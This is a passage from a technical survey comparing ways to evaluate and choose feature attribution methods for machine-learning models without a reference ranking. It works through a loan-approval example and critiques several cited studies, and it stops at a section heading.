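A tester can combine methods instead of choosing between them. In the running example, Method 1 ranks the features A, C, B, D, E, F, and Method 2 ranks them A, B, D, C, E, F. The average ranks are 1 for A, 2.5 for B, 3 for C, 3.5 for D, 5 for E and 6 for F. Averaging recovers the reference order here because the two methods make different mistakes.

Averaging the ranks works less well if some of the methods are near copies of each other. Adding a variant of Method 2 with the same ranking would tie C and D at an average rank of 3.33. A second variant would put D ahead of C, which is Method 2's error.

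Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, tested several ways of combining feature attributions from different methods on six synthetic datasets. In each dataset, three or four features determined the target and the rest were noise. The researchers trained six types of model on each dataset. The attribution methods included LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs.

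WISCA, their own rule, first rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then gives more weight to attributions for confident predictions. For a predicted probability p, the weight is

1 − 4p(1 − p)

so a prediction with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0 and one with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.64. This could be a poor choice for a bank that cares most about borderline applicants, because their attributions would hardly count.

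On four of the six datasets, WISCA ranked all the expected features above the noise for every model. Compared with a simple vote, in which each method votes for its top features, it did slightly worse on one of the other two datasets and slightly better on the other. The geometric mean did badly because a single score of zero makes a feature's combined score zero, even if its other scores are 0.9 and 0.8.

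WISCA's rankings were usually closest to those of the best single methods, which were permutation importance and random forest importance scores. When nobody knows which method is best, combining methods as WISCA does may still produce a ranking close to the best method's.

The test was fairly easy, though. The features seem to have been independent, so no correlated features could mislead several methods at once. The score also ignored the order of the expected features. In one dataset, the target formula multiplied one feature by 13 and another by only 1.5, but a ranking that reversed them could still get the maximum score.

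The researchers also applied WISCA to real data on cervical cancer risk. For three of the six models, the combined ranking gave high importance to the record's identification number. Those models may have used the number, or several methods may have overrated it, but one can't tell which from the combined ranking. Banegas-Luna and colleagues conclude that people must validate the results on real data, although such checks mainly test plausibility.

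Laberge and colleagues point out that there is usually no correct ranking against which to compare different ways of combining attributions. When combining several models' predictions, by contrast, one can compare an average with a majority vote by checking both against known outcomes.

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the feature rankings from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through a network to its inputs). It then moves a feature down if the methods disagree about the sign of its score. Averaging the scores can hide this disagreement, since 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero even though both scores mark the feature as important. But these three methods are closely related, so their agreement on a sign may add little evidence.

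### Training models so that methods agree

Another approach is to change the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to make plain gradients and integrated gradients give similar scores. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much weight the second goal gets, and they used 0.5 for their main comparison.

The training increased agreement, even between methods it did not target. On California Housing, pairwise agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%.

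This could have happened because the methods had all become equally uninformative. To check, the researchers doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. The table shows the results for SHAP, along with the models' accuracy in the main experiment without random features.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, agreement training | Random feature in SHAP's top five, ordinary training | Random feature in SHAP's top five, agreement training |
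| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 8.7% | 20.4% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that agreement training did not corrupt the attributions. Random rankings would have put a random feature in the top five more than 98% of the time, so the attributions remained informative. On Bank Marketing and Electricity, random features generally appeared there less often after agreement training. On California Housing, however, agreement improved but random features appeared more often for five of the six methods, and the rate for SHAP more than doubled.

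A method could pass this check by keeping random features out of its top five and still put the real ones in the wrong order. A faithful method could also fail it, because it should give a random feature some importance if the network has learned to use that feature.

Agreement training made the networks behave more like linear models, which may partly explain why the methods agreed. But when the researchers made other networks more linear with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, agreement barely improved. Agreement training also changes the model, so it doesn't show which attribution was right for a model already in use. It may suit a company that is still designing its model and will accept a small loss of accuracy.

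### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing methods requires no reference and often takes only a few more lines of code. It is worth doing mainly because disagreement can reveal a problem, even when agreement proves little.

In the earlier example, each method was right 70% of the time. If they disagree, the chance that a given one is right falls to 0.7 × 0.3/0.492 = 0.43, and there is a 15% chance that both are wrong. These figures stay the same if one method sometimes copies the other, because the two can disagree only when it doesn't. Copying therefore weakens only the evidence from agreement. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about people, who often have reason to be less confident when well-informed others disagree with them.

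The warning applies only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods remove features and how they treat interactions, and it shows that correlated features can cause disagreement even without any interaction. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with it. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both equal 1 for the input in question. Two Shapley methods can score these features differently with no error in either calculation. A method that fills in missing features independently gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. A method that estimates x₁ from x₂ when x₁ is missing gets an estimate of 0.8, and the scores become 0.6 and 0.4.

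A tester should therefore give the methods the same baseline and the same way of removing features where possible, then rerun them with more samples. If the disagreement disappears, the tester has found its cause. If it remains, the methods may still define importance differently, or one of them may be wrong.

People who know the subject can help decide which disagreements deserve more work. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays two versions of SHAP, LIME and a random forest's own decision rules side by side. Three specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the scores. This evidence is encouraging but thin, and it concerns the tool's usefulness, not whether the specialists reached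 correct conclusions about the model.

A tester can also limit the report to the parts of the ranking that the methods agree on. Methods 1 and 2 agree that A comes first, that B comes above D, and that E and F come last, in that order. They rank C differently, so a bank that wants to give applicants three reasons would need to investigate C before relying on either method.

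## Tests of an attribution method that need no reference

Methods 1 and 2 disagree about C, and a tester without a reference can investigate by experimenting on the model. One test removes a feature, which should change the output if the feature matters as much as its score suggests. Other tests retrain the model without its top-ranked features, predict its output from those features alone, or rebuild its output from the explanation. Each test relies on an assumption about how an important feature behaves instead of on a reference.

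### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

The deletion test starts with the full input and replaces features with their baseline values, one at a time, from the top of the ranking down. The tester runs the model after each replacement and adds up the outputs. The insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores them in the same order. If s₁, s₂, … is the method's ranking of n features, then

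Deletion = Σ f(x with s₁, …, sₖ at their baseline values), summed over k = 1, …, n

Insertion = Σ f(x with only s₁, …, sₖ at their actual values), summed over k = 1, …, n

A good ranking makes the model's output fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test, so a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score are better.

Suppose the running example's model is the linear one used earlier to compare coefficients with contributions, and the baseline values are the features' means. Setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its contribution. The output, measured as a difference from the average, starts at 1. With Method 1's order, it falls to 0.60, 0.36, 0.11, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, which add up to a deletion score of 1.14. With Method 2's order, it falls to 0.60, 0.35, 0.29, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, for a score of 1.31. The best possible score is 1.13. Each method swaps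 two features, which adds the difference between their contributions to the best score, 0.01 for Method 1 and 0.18 for Method 2. Method 1 therefore does better on this test, which doesn't use the reference scores.

Fidelity tests often use a single cutoff, k. Removing the top k features should change the output a lot, and keeping only those features should change it little. With k = 3, the output is 0.89 when only Method 1's top features are kept and 0.71 when only Method 2's are kept.

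Testing fidelity at a single value of k can mislead when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has either a guarantor or collateral, and this applicant has both. Removing either one changes nothing, so a fidelity test at k = 1 shows no effect from a feature that would have been enough for approval. At k = 2 the test removes both and shows the full effect.

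### The baseline can decide the winner

All these tests remove features, and the way they do it can reverse the result. A tester could subtract random noise that averages 1 from each feature instead of setting the feature to its mean. In the linear model, the output then falls on average by the feature's weight, however far the feature was from its mean. D has the largest weight, 0.60, but a contribution of only 0.06, so a method that ranks D too high now scores better.

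| Ranking | Deletion, features set to their means | Deletion, noise subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method 1 | 1.14 | −0.48 |
| Method 2 | 1.31 | −0.85 |

Lower is better in both columns, so Method 1 wins the first test and Method 2 wins the second.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that this happens in any linear model. With a baseline of zero, methods that rank features by weight times value, such as integrated gradients and Gradient × Input, get the best deletion scores. They conclude that with added uniform noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank by weight, get the best scores. The second proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the reverse order gets the lowest score. The result holds if the noise is subtracted, as in the table, so the main conclusion still holds.

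They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier, using over 2,000 images. Their baselines included noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the baseline. The rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

For the ResNet50, insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues traced this stability to a different fault. Insertion starts with an image made up entirely of baseline values, which is unlike the training images. They measured how unfamiliar an image was by its distance, in the model's internal features, to the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score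 came from fairly normal ones. A method can therefore get a high insertion score by quickly making the image look normal again, even if it doesn't find the evidence for the prediction.

None of the baselines tested both removed information well and kept images familiar. Even an image made entirely of baseline values usually led to a confident prediction, so grey or black pixels that look empty to people still carried information for the model. Filling the gaps with a generative model can also leave the evidence in the image. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

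They propose creating an image that brings the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, and using its pixels as the baseline. This baseline removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training images. This is a sensible way to choose a baseline, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

### When the score becomes the target

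A tester could also search directly for the order of features with the best deletion score, without using an attribution method. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, cites work by Wang and Wang (2024) that optimises the score this way. The resulting orders change the prediction as much as possible but no longer serve to describe the model's behaviour.

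The earlier column of 0s and 2s shows how this can happen. The model gave strange outputs only at the column's mean, so a search that uses the mean as its baseline could rank the column first, even though the column's real values never affect a prediction.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make a more general version of the argument. Many scores test whether an attribution predicts the model's output at synthetic points z near the input x. With φᵢ for the attribution of feature i, they average the error in

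f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σ φᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)

Choosing the φᵢ that minimise the error in any such score is itself an attribution method. With squared error and points drawn from a normal distribution around the input, this method is a form of LIME, and it approaches the gradient as the points move closer to the input. With points made by switching features between their actual and average values, and suitable weights, it becomes SHAP. The choice of synthetic points and weights therefore determines which method scores best.

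Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to the prediction gap, which measures how much the output changes when noise disturbs the top features. The argument applies less closely there, because the prediction gap depends only on which features are at the top, not on the sizes of their scores. Still, a method that closely resembles a test has an advantage in it. A good result then shows that the method optimises the quantity the test measures well, which is useful only to someone who wants that quantity.

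### Removing features and retraining

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, one remedy is to retrain the model on them. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester calculates attributions for every example in the training, validation and test data, removes the same share of top-ranked features from each example, and trains a new model on the result. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed features were important. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

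Cai and colleagues argue that the test caused much of this failure. ROAR assumes that removing the top features leaves almost no useful information about the label. But an attribution describes which features one model uses, and the data may contain others that predict the label equally well. Suppose a bank's data contains both monthly and annual income, and its model uses only monthly income. A faithful method ranks monthly income first. ROAR then removes monthly income and trains a new model, which learns to use annual income and is just as accurate, so the faithful method appears to have failed.

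Negative attributions cause a second problem, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes features from the highest signed attribution down, so strongly negative features stay in the data, and those are often informative about the label. A feature can even have a negative attribution when it supports the predicted class, if it supports another class more. Suppose two classes start with equal scores, and so probabilities of 0.5. If a feature adds 1 to the first class's score and 2 to the second's, the first class's probability falls to 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. The feature's attribution for the first class is negative, but a new model could still use the feature to recognise that class.

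Sorting by absolute value fixes the sign problem but not the problem of duplicate information. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest. The test then measures how accurate a model is with the features the method selected, and higher accuracy is better. The version that needs the least compute, KAFT-C, keeps the original model's hidden layers fixed and adjusts only the last layer to the altered data. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training rounds, it was about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model under test, because most of that model doesn't change.

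They combined KAFT-C with a version that removes features by absolute score, and measured the area between the two curves of accuracy against the share of features removed. A larger area means the attribution method better separates useful features from useless ones.

| Images and model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
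| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

In the three smaller settings, ROAR had scored all three methods below random rankings. The new tests ranked integrated gradients first each time. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the tests work, because they had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to win. This is weak evidence, because integrated gradients used the same baseline value that the test used for removed pixels, which gave it the kind of advantage that Picard and colleagues describe.

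When integrated gradients did badly on the Swin transformer, the researchers looked for a fault in the method rather than in the test. One explanation they suggested is that interacting features cancel out. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features zero because they stay equal along the path. Adding noise to the path raised the area on the Swin transformer from 3.31 to 30.05, which fits this explanation. But no result could count against the test if good results are taken to confirm it and bad ones are blamed on the method.

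Another weakness of tests that keep features is that the pattern of remaining pixels can reveal the class to the new model. If a method always ranked the top-left pixel first for cats and the top-right pixel first for dogs, the new model could classify every image correctly, even though the ranking would describe nothing the original model does. Freezing the hidden layers makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

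### AXE

AXE, the test that Rawal and colleagues propose, involves neither synthetic inputs nor retraining of the original model. It rests on the idea that an explanation is good if the features it ranks highest predict what the model does. They start from three principles for any measure of explanation quality:

- *Local contextualization*: the measure should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs.
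- *Model relativism*: the measure should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
- *On-manifold evaluation*: the measure should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data.

To calculate AXE, the tester takes the n features with the largest absolute scores for each input. Using only those features, the tester finds the k rows of the dataset closest to the input and predicts the model's output from its outputs on those rows. The AXE score is the share of inputs for which this prediction matches the model's actual output. The tester can also average the score over every n, which makes it depend on the whole ranking.

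Rawal and colleagues illustrate the test with a model that outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever x₂ is. The data forms four clusters centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the input (2, 2), if an explanation ranks x₁ first, the neighbours all have x₁ near 2, and the model outputs 1 for all of them. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, and the model outputs 1 for only about half of them. AXE therefore favours the correct explanation. The prediction gap can't distinguish the two explanations if the noise is too small to push x₁ below zero, because perturbing either feature then leaves the output unchanged.

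Their main experiment uses an attack by Slack and colleagues (2019) that hides discrimination. The attacked model decides by race or gender on real inputs. On the synthetic inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, it switches to a harmless feature, so the explanation shows that feature as most important. The researchers built ten such models from three datasets about credit and crime. They then wrote explanations that put either the protected feature or a harmless one first, and checked which scored better.

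AXE gave the correct explanation the higher score for all ten models. The prediction gap for important features failed on three, and the gap for unimportant features failed on seven. For a credit model built to fool LIME, AXE gave 1.00 to the correct explanation and 0.68 to the false one, while the prediction gap gave 0.032 and 0.148. This is good evidence that AXE resists attacks based on synthetic inputs. The test also favoured AXE, because each model's decision on real data depended on a single feature, which could therefore predict that decision almost perfectly.

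AXE does worse when features carry the same information. Suppose a model approves applicants with incomes above a certain level, and those applicants are exactly the ones with homes above a certain value. An explanation that ranks home value first will score about as well as one that ranks income first, although the model doesn't use home value. A second model that uses home value and ignores income would make the same prediction for every row. AXE uses only the data, the predictions and the explanation, so any explanation gets the same score for both models.

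In the follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the three principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently. They argue that explanations should reveal these differences, and they say AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions. But it can't distinguish the two loan models above, which are the hardest case in such a set. Only an applicant with a high income and a cheap home would show which feature each model uses, and the third principle excludes that applicant because the data contains no one similar. The paper's evidence is the same ten-model experiment as in 2025.

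### The case against ground-truth explanations

Rawal and colleagues also use their principles to argue against reference rankings. When a linear model's coefficients serve as the reference, the correct feature ranking is the same for every applicant, which violates local contextualization. They argue that reference-based measures also violate model relativism, because very different models can produce the same result. If the coefficients change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.99 and 0.01, the first feature still ranks first, and measures such as rank agreement don't change. A human-drawn region on an image is also the same for every model.

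Defenders of reference rankings have good replies to much of this. The first objection applies to coefficients, not to references in general, because a reference based on contributions differs between applicants. The second applies to measures that use only ranks or signs. If an explanation gives scores of 0.7 and 0.3, its L1 distance from the coefficients is 0 for the first model and 0.58 for the second. Someone who only wants to know which feature comes first doesn't need different answers for the two models. The objection to human-drawn regions is correct, but it concerns references that measure plausibility.

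On-manifold evaluation is harder to accept as a general rule. A bank may want to know what its model would do with unusual applicants, or which of two correlated columns the model uses. Answering either question requires inputs that are rare or missing in the data. The principle suits people who only want to predict how a model will treat ordinary cases.

Using AXE requires no reference, but the evidence that it works also relies on known answers. In both the four-cluster example and the attack, the researchers built the model and knew which feature determined its output, so they had a reference for checking whether AXE favoured the right explanation.

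### Rebuilding the model's predictions

AXE uses only the identity of the top features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) instead turns the full explanation into a predictor and tests how well that predictor reproduces the model's outputs on new inputs.

Partial dependence is the simplest case. For each value v of a feature, it gives the model's average output when every row has that feature set to v and keeps its other values. This produces one curve per feature. To predict the output for a new input, the tester reads each feature's curve at its actual value, adds up the readings as deviations from the average, and adds the average output. The score is

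R² = 1 − Σ (model's output − rebuilt output)² / Σ (model's output − average output)²

with the sums taken over inputs that played no part in making the explanation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

SHAP needs an extra step because it gives scores for individual inputs rather than curves. Selbæk and Hammer sort the training inputs by a feature's value, divide them into 20 groups, average the feature's SHAP scores within each group and join the averages into a curve. They do the same for LIME after multiplying each slope by the feature's deviation from its mean. To fit the curves to the model's output, they adjust only one constant, which sets the overall level. A flexible predictor could learn information missing from the explanation and so score well even when the explanation is poor.

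Predicting a new output by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby inputs does not test whether the individual scores are right. SHAP scores always add up to the output minus the average output, so the totals are the same however a method divides the credit among the features. Invented scores with the same totals would give the same prediction.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible reconstruction from one curve per feature, and any remaining error comes from interactions, which no such set of curves can capture. Testers can use this to distinguish a poor explanation from a model that single-feature curves can't describe. The guarantee no longer holds when features are correlated.

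The tests used 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs, with four types of model. The table shows the average R² on the real data, and its second column allows a fitted multiplier for each curve. The table also includes accumulated local effects, which builds each curve from changes in the model's prediction within narrow ranges of the feature.

| Explanation | Curves added as they are | Curves with fitted multipliers |
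| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. It lost on all five synthetic designs with independent features, but by only 0.005 on average. The loss fits the theory, since partial dependence is the best possible method on these designs. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking of the methods depends entirely on whether the features are correlated. This comparison can't establish that, because the real and synthetic datasets also differ in other ways.

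With fitted multipliers, SHAP's lead over partial dependence shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead comes from the size of the curves and not their shape. Much of LIME's deficit also comes from size, because its software shrinks the slopes towards zero. This matters to a user who needs accurate amounts, but it may matter much less to someone who only wants a ranking.

Exact local attributions can also score zero on this test. One example is f = x₁x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and each feature's SHAP score is 1/2. At (1, −1) the output is −1 and each score is −1/2. When the tester averages the scores of x₁ over the inputs where x₁ = 1, they cancel and the curve is flat. The rebuilt predictor therefore always outputs the average. This test suits explanations of a model's overall behaviour better than explanations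 of single predictions.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

One way to check these tests is to damage an explanation by a known amount and see whether its score gets worse. Selbæk and Hammer did this with six metrics on the 13 real datasets. They added random noise to each feature's curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the variation in the curve. They also shuffled each curve's values along the feature's range, so that a low income might get the effect that belonged to a high one. Shuffling keeps all the effect sizes but removes their connection with the feature's values.

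Besides their own R², they tested five established metrics. Faithfulness correlation sets random groups of features to their means and correlates the change in output with the group's total score. Infidelity adds small random noise to the input and measures how badly the scores predict the change in output. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness both measure how concentrated the scores are on a few features, with more concentration counted as better.

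The table shows how often each metric gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one. Chance is 0.5.

| Damage | Faithfulness correlation | R² of the rebuilt predictor | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Sparseness | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.757 | 0.368 | 0.341 |
| Noise 1 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.887 | 0.361 | 0.333 |
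| Noise 2 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.364 | 0.338 |
| Shuffled | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.347 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Average | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.738 | 0.346 | 0.324 |

Infidelity detected heavy noise well, but it gave the shuffled explanation the better score about two times out of three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the effect sizes, which shuffling leaves unchanged. The running example shows another possible reason. In a linear model with small independent noise, infidelity is proportional to Σ (φᵢ − wᵢ)², where wᵢ is the weight, so it is best when the scores equal the weights. The correct contributions differ from the weights only for D, which makes the sum 0.292. Swapping the scores of A and D lowers the sum to 0.156, so infidelity improves even though the ranking of contributions is now badly wrong.

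Complexity and sparseness did worse than chance at every level of damage. Noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features, and both metrics improve when the scores are more concentrated. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the total score, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and lower is better. It is 1.41 for the running example's reference scores. Raising F's score from 0.02 to 1.02 ranks the least important feature first, yet complexity improves to 1.35. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so the result shows only that a simple explanation is not necessarily correct.

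A metric that does well in this table doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness either. An explanation that gives the same scores for every input gets a perfect max-sensitivity, because it never changes. Max-sensitivity probably did well here because noise and shuffling make smooth curves jagged. Other damage, such as replacing every curve with a flat line, would improve the max-sensitivity score.

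The type of damage can also favour particular metrics. Selbæk and Hammer point out that they damaged curves, which their own metric uses directly. They don't claim that their metric is better than faithfulness correlation, since chance could easily have produced the difference between the two.

Chan, Kong and Liang proposed a related measure, diagnosticity, in 2022. The diagnosticity of a metric is the probability that it gives a more faithful explanation a better score than a less faithful one. In practice, randomly generated scores stand in for the less faithful explanation. A metric that fails this test is useless, but the test is easy, and someone choosing between SHAP and LIME isn't considering random scores. Graded damage is a harder test because a lightly damaged explanation is still close to the original.

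Both approaches compare an explanation with something worse, but choosing a method requires comparing two undamaged explanations. A metric that succeeds at the first task can fail at the second. Selbæk and Hammer, for example, found that their R², faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity metrics each detected damage more than 95% of the time. But when they used the metrics to rank the four explanation methods on the same model and data, the R² rankings had an average correlation of only 0.45 with the faithfulness correlation rankings and 0.04 with the max-sensitivity rankings.

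The two deletion tests from the running example behave in the same way. Here the damage is to reverse each method's ranking.

| Ranking | Deletion, features set to their means | Deletion, noise subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method 1 | 1.14 | −0.48 |
| Method 1, reversed | 3.86 | 1.70 |
| Method 2 | 1.31 | −0.85 |
| Method 2, reversed | 3.69 | 2.07 |

Both tests detect the damage to both methods by a wide margin, but they rank Method 1 and Method 2 in opposite orders. Damaging the methods further would not show which order is correct.

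## Making the choice

Someone explaining a model without a reference ranking still has to choose an attribution method, even when the available tests disagree. It helps to start with how people will use the method's ranking, because two methods that rank the features differently may still give the same answer to the question people are using the ranking to answer.

### Starting from the use

Suppose a bank has run Methods 1 and 2 on the model in the running example. An auditor with time to check only one feature would choose A whichever method the bank used, so the bank doesn't need to choose between them.

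Method 1 is the better choice for a loan officer who must give a rejected applicant three reasons in any order, because Method 2 gives D instead of C. A bank without reference scores could test only C and D on the model, without checking the rest of the ranking.

An engineer who wants to simplify the model by removing the lowest-ranked features needs the full ranking. The number of ordering errors doesn't distinguish the two methods, but the sizes of the misplaced features' scores do. The loss in the table is the sum of the removed features' reference scores, so smaller is better.

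| Features removed | Smallest possible loss | Loss with Method 1 | Loss with Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Method 1 is better by 0.18 if the engineer removes three features and worse by only 0.01 if she removes four, so it is safer if she doesn't yet know how many to remove. If she has no reference scores, she can estimate the losses by removing the features from the model's input and measuring the change in output, although the result depends on the baseline value.

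The intended use also determines how a method should fill in missing features. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) recommends filling them in independently of the remaining features when the goal is to explain a model's decision, such as refusing a loan, so that a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit. For questions about the data, such as how RNA sequences affect the response to a drug, it recommends estimating the missing features from correlated ones. The bank can therefore rule out methods that estimate missing features from correlated ones before it tests anything.

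### Testing on a stand-in model

When a deployed model has no known reference ranking, a tester can score the candidate methods on a similar stand-in model that has one, then apply the best method to the deployed model. This works only if the methods' order from best to worst is the same on both models, but their scores can differ. A method that scores 0.9 on the stand-in and 0.7 on the deployed model is still the right choice if the other methods score lower on both.

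The tester needs artificial data that resembles the real data. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (Barr, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed generating it with copulas. A copula describes how features depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. The tester could copy the distributions of income and age from the real applicants and then set the correlation between the two.

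Liu and colleagues' library, XAI-Bench, also generates data with adjustable correlation and can imitate a real dataset. Because the tester knows the distribution behind the data, they can calculate the model's expected output for any set of known features, and from those outputs the exact Shapley values. With real data, they would need enough rows for every combination of feature values.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handwritten models. These models give a more certain reference but may have little in common with a deployed ensemble of 500 trees. A compromise is to train a model of the deployed type on the artificial data and calculate the reference from that model instead of from the rule.

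Katakam (2026) used the rule in *AGOP-IxG*. Katakam created three artificial tasks with 20 features each, trained a neural network on each, and compared five attribution methods. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is a version of Gradient × Input that keeps only the directions in which gradients were large across the training data. The table shows the average rank correlation with the reference.

| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
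| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

AGOP-IxG came first on all three tasks, but the networks for the nonlinear and interaction tasks fitted their training data perfectly, even though Katakam had added random noise when generating the labels. They must have memorised some of that noise, possibly using features that don't affect the label. The reference gives those features zero because it comes from the rule used to generate the labels. A method that filters out weak gradients could therefore match the reference better by leaving out part of what the network does. Katakam scored only correctly classified examples, but this only reduces the problem, because a network can classify an example correctly while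 relying on features that don't affect the label.

Katakam also ran the remove-and-retrain test on two real datasets, where AGOP-IxG ranked last of the five methods on one and third on the other. These results don't show that the order found on the artificial tasks fails to hold on real data, because the methods' scores on each dataset were within 0.01 of each other, and the retraining test measures a global ranking while the artificial tasks measured local ones. A test on real data can check the artificial tasks only if both measure the same thing.

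### What to match, and how to check it

The stand-in should match the deployed model in the properties that could change the order of the methods.

- **Feature dependence.** In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, SHAP lost to partial dependence on independent features but usually beat it on real data.
- **Interactions.** LIME fell from second place on Katakam's linear task to last on the interaction task, because a straight-line fit can't represent a product of features.
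- **Number of features.** A method that samples 2,000 feature sets can cover all 64 sets of six features, but hardly any of the 2⁵⁰ sets of 50 features. A small stand-in therefore flatters it.
- **Model family.** A decision tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, so a gradient method that works on a neural network gives zeros on a tree.

The effect of feature dependence also varies with the model family. Selbæk and Hammer measured how much better partial dependence curves reproduced a model's output when each curve had a fitted multiplier. With independent features, the multipliers made almost no difference for three of the four model families. At a correlation of 0.85, they improved R² by 59% for neural networks but only 3.9% for random forests trained on the same data.

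Selbæk and Hammer suggest using this gain in R² as an easily computed sign of feature dependence. A tester could also use it to tune the artificial data that stands in for the real data, adjusting the correlation until a model of the deployed type shows about the same gain on both. They put the gain at 1–2% for correlations typical of real tables. But on their real datasets the multipliers raised the average R² by about 15%, so a correlation of 0.3 in the artificial data may be much too weak. The gain is only a rough guide, because other errors in the curves also increase it.

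The tester can find out which properties matter for a particular pair of methods by building several stand-ins and varying each property separately. In this invented example, a method's score is the share of applicants for whom it finds the right three reasons.

| Correlation | Interactions | Method 1 | Method 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0 | Strong | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.86 | 0.80 |
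| 0.3 | Strong | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | Strong | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Correlation between features changes which method wins, while interactions lower both scores but never change the winner. The bank therefore needs to know whether its features are correlated, which is easier to check than how strong the interactions in its model are. If the features are correlated, it should choose Method 1. The bank couldn't use the stand-ins to choose a method if the winner changed with a property it couldn't measure.

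### How far the order of methods carries over

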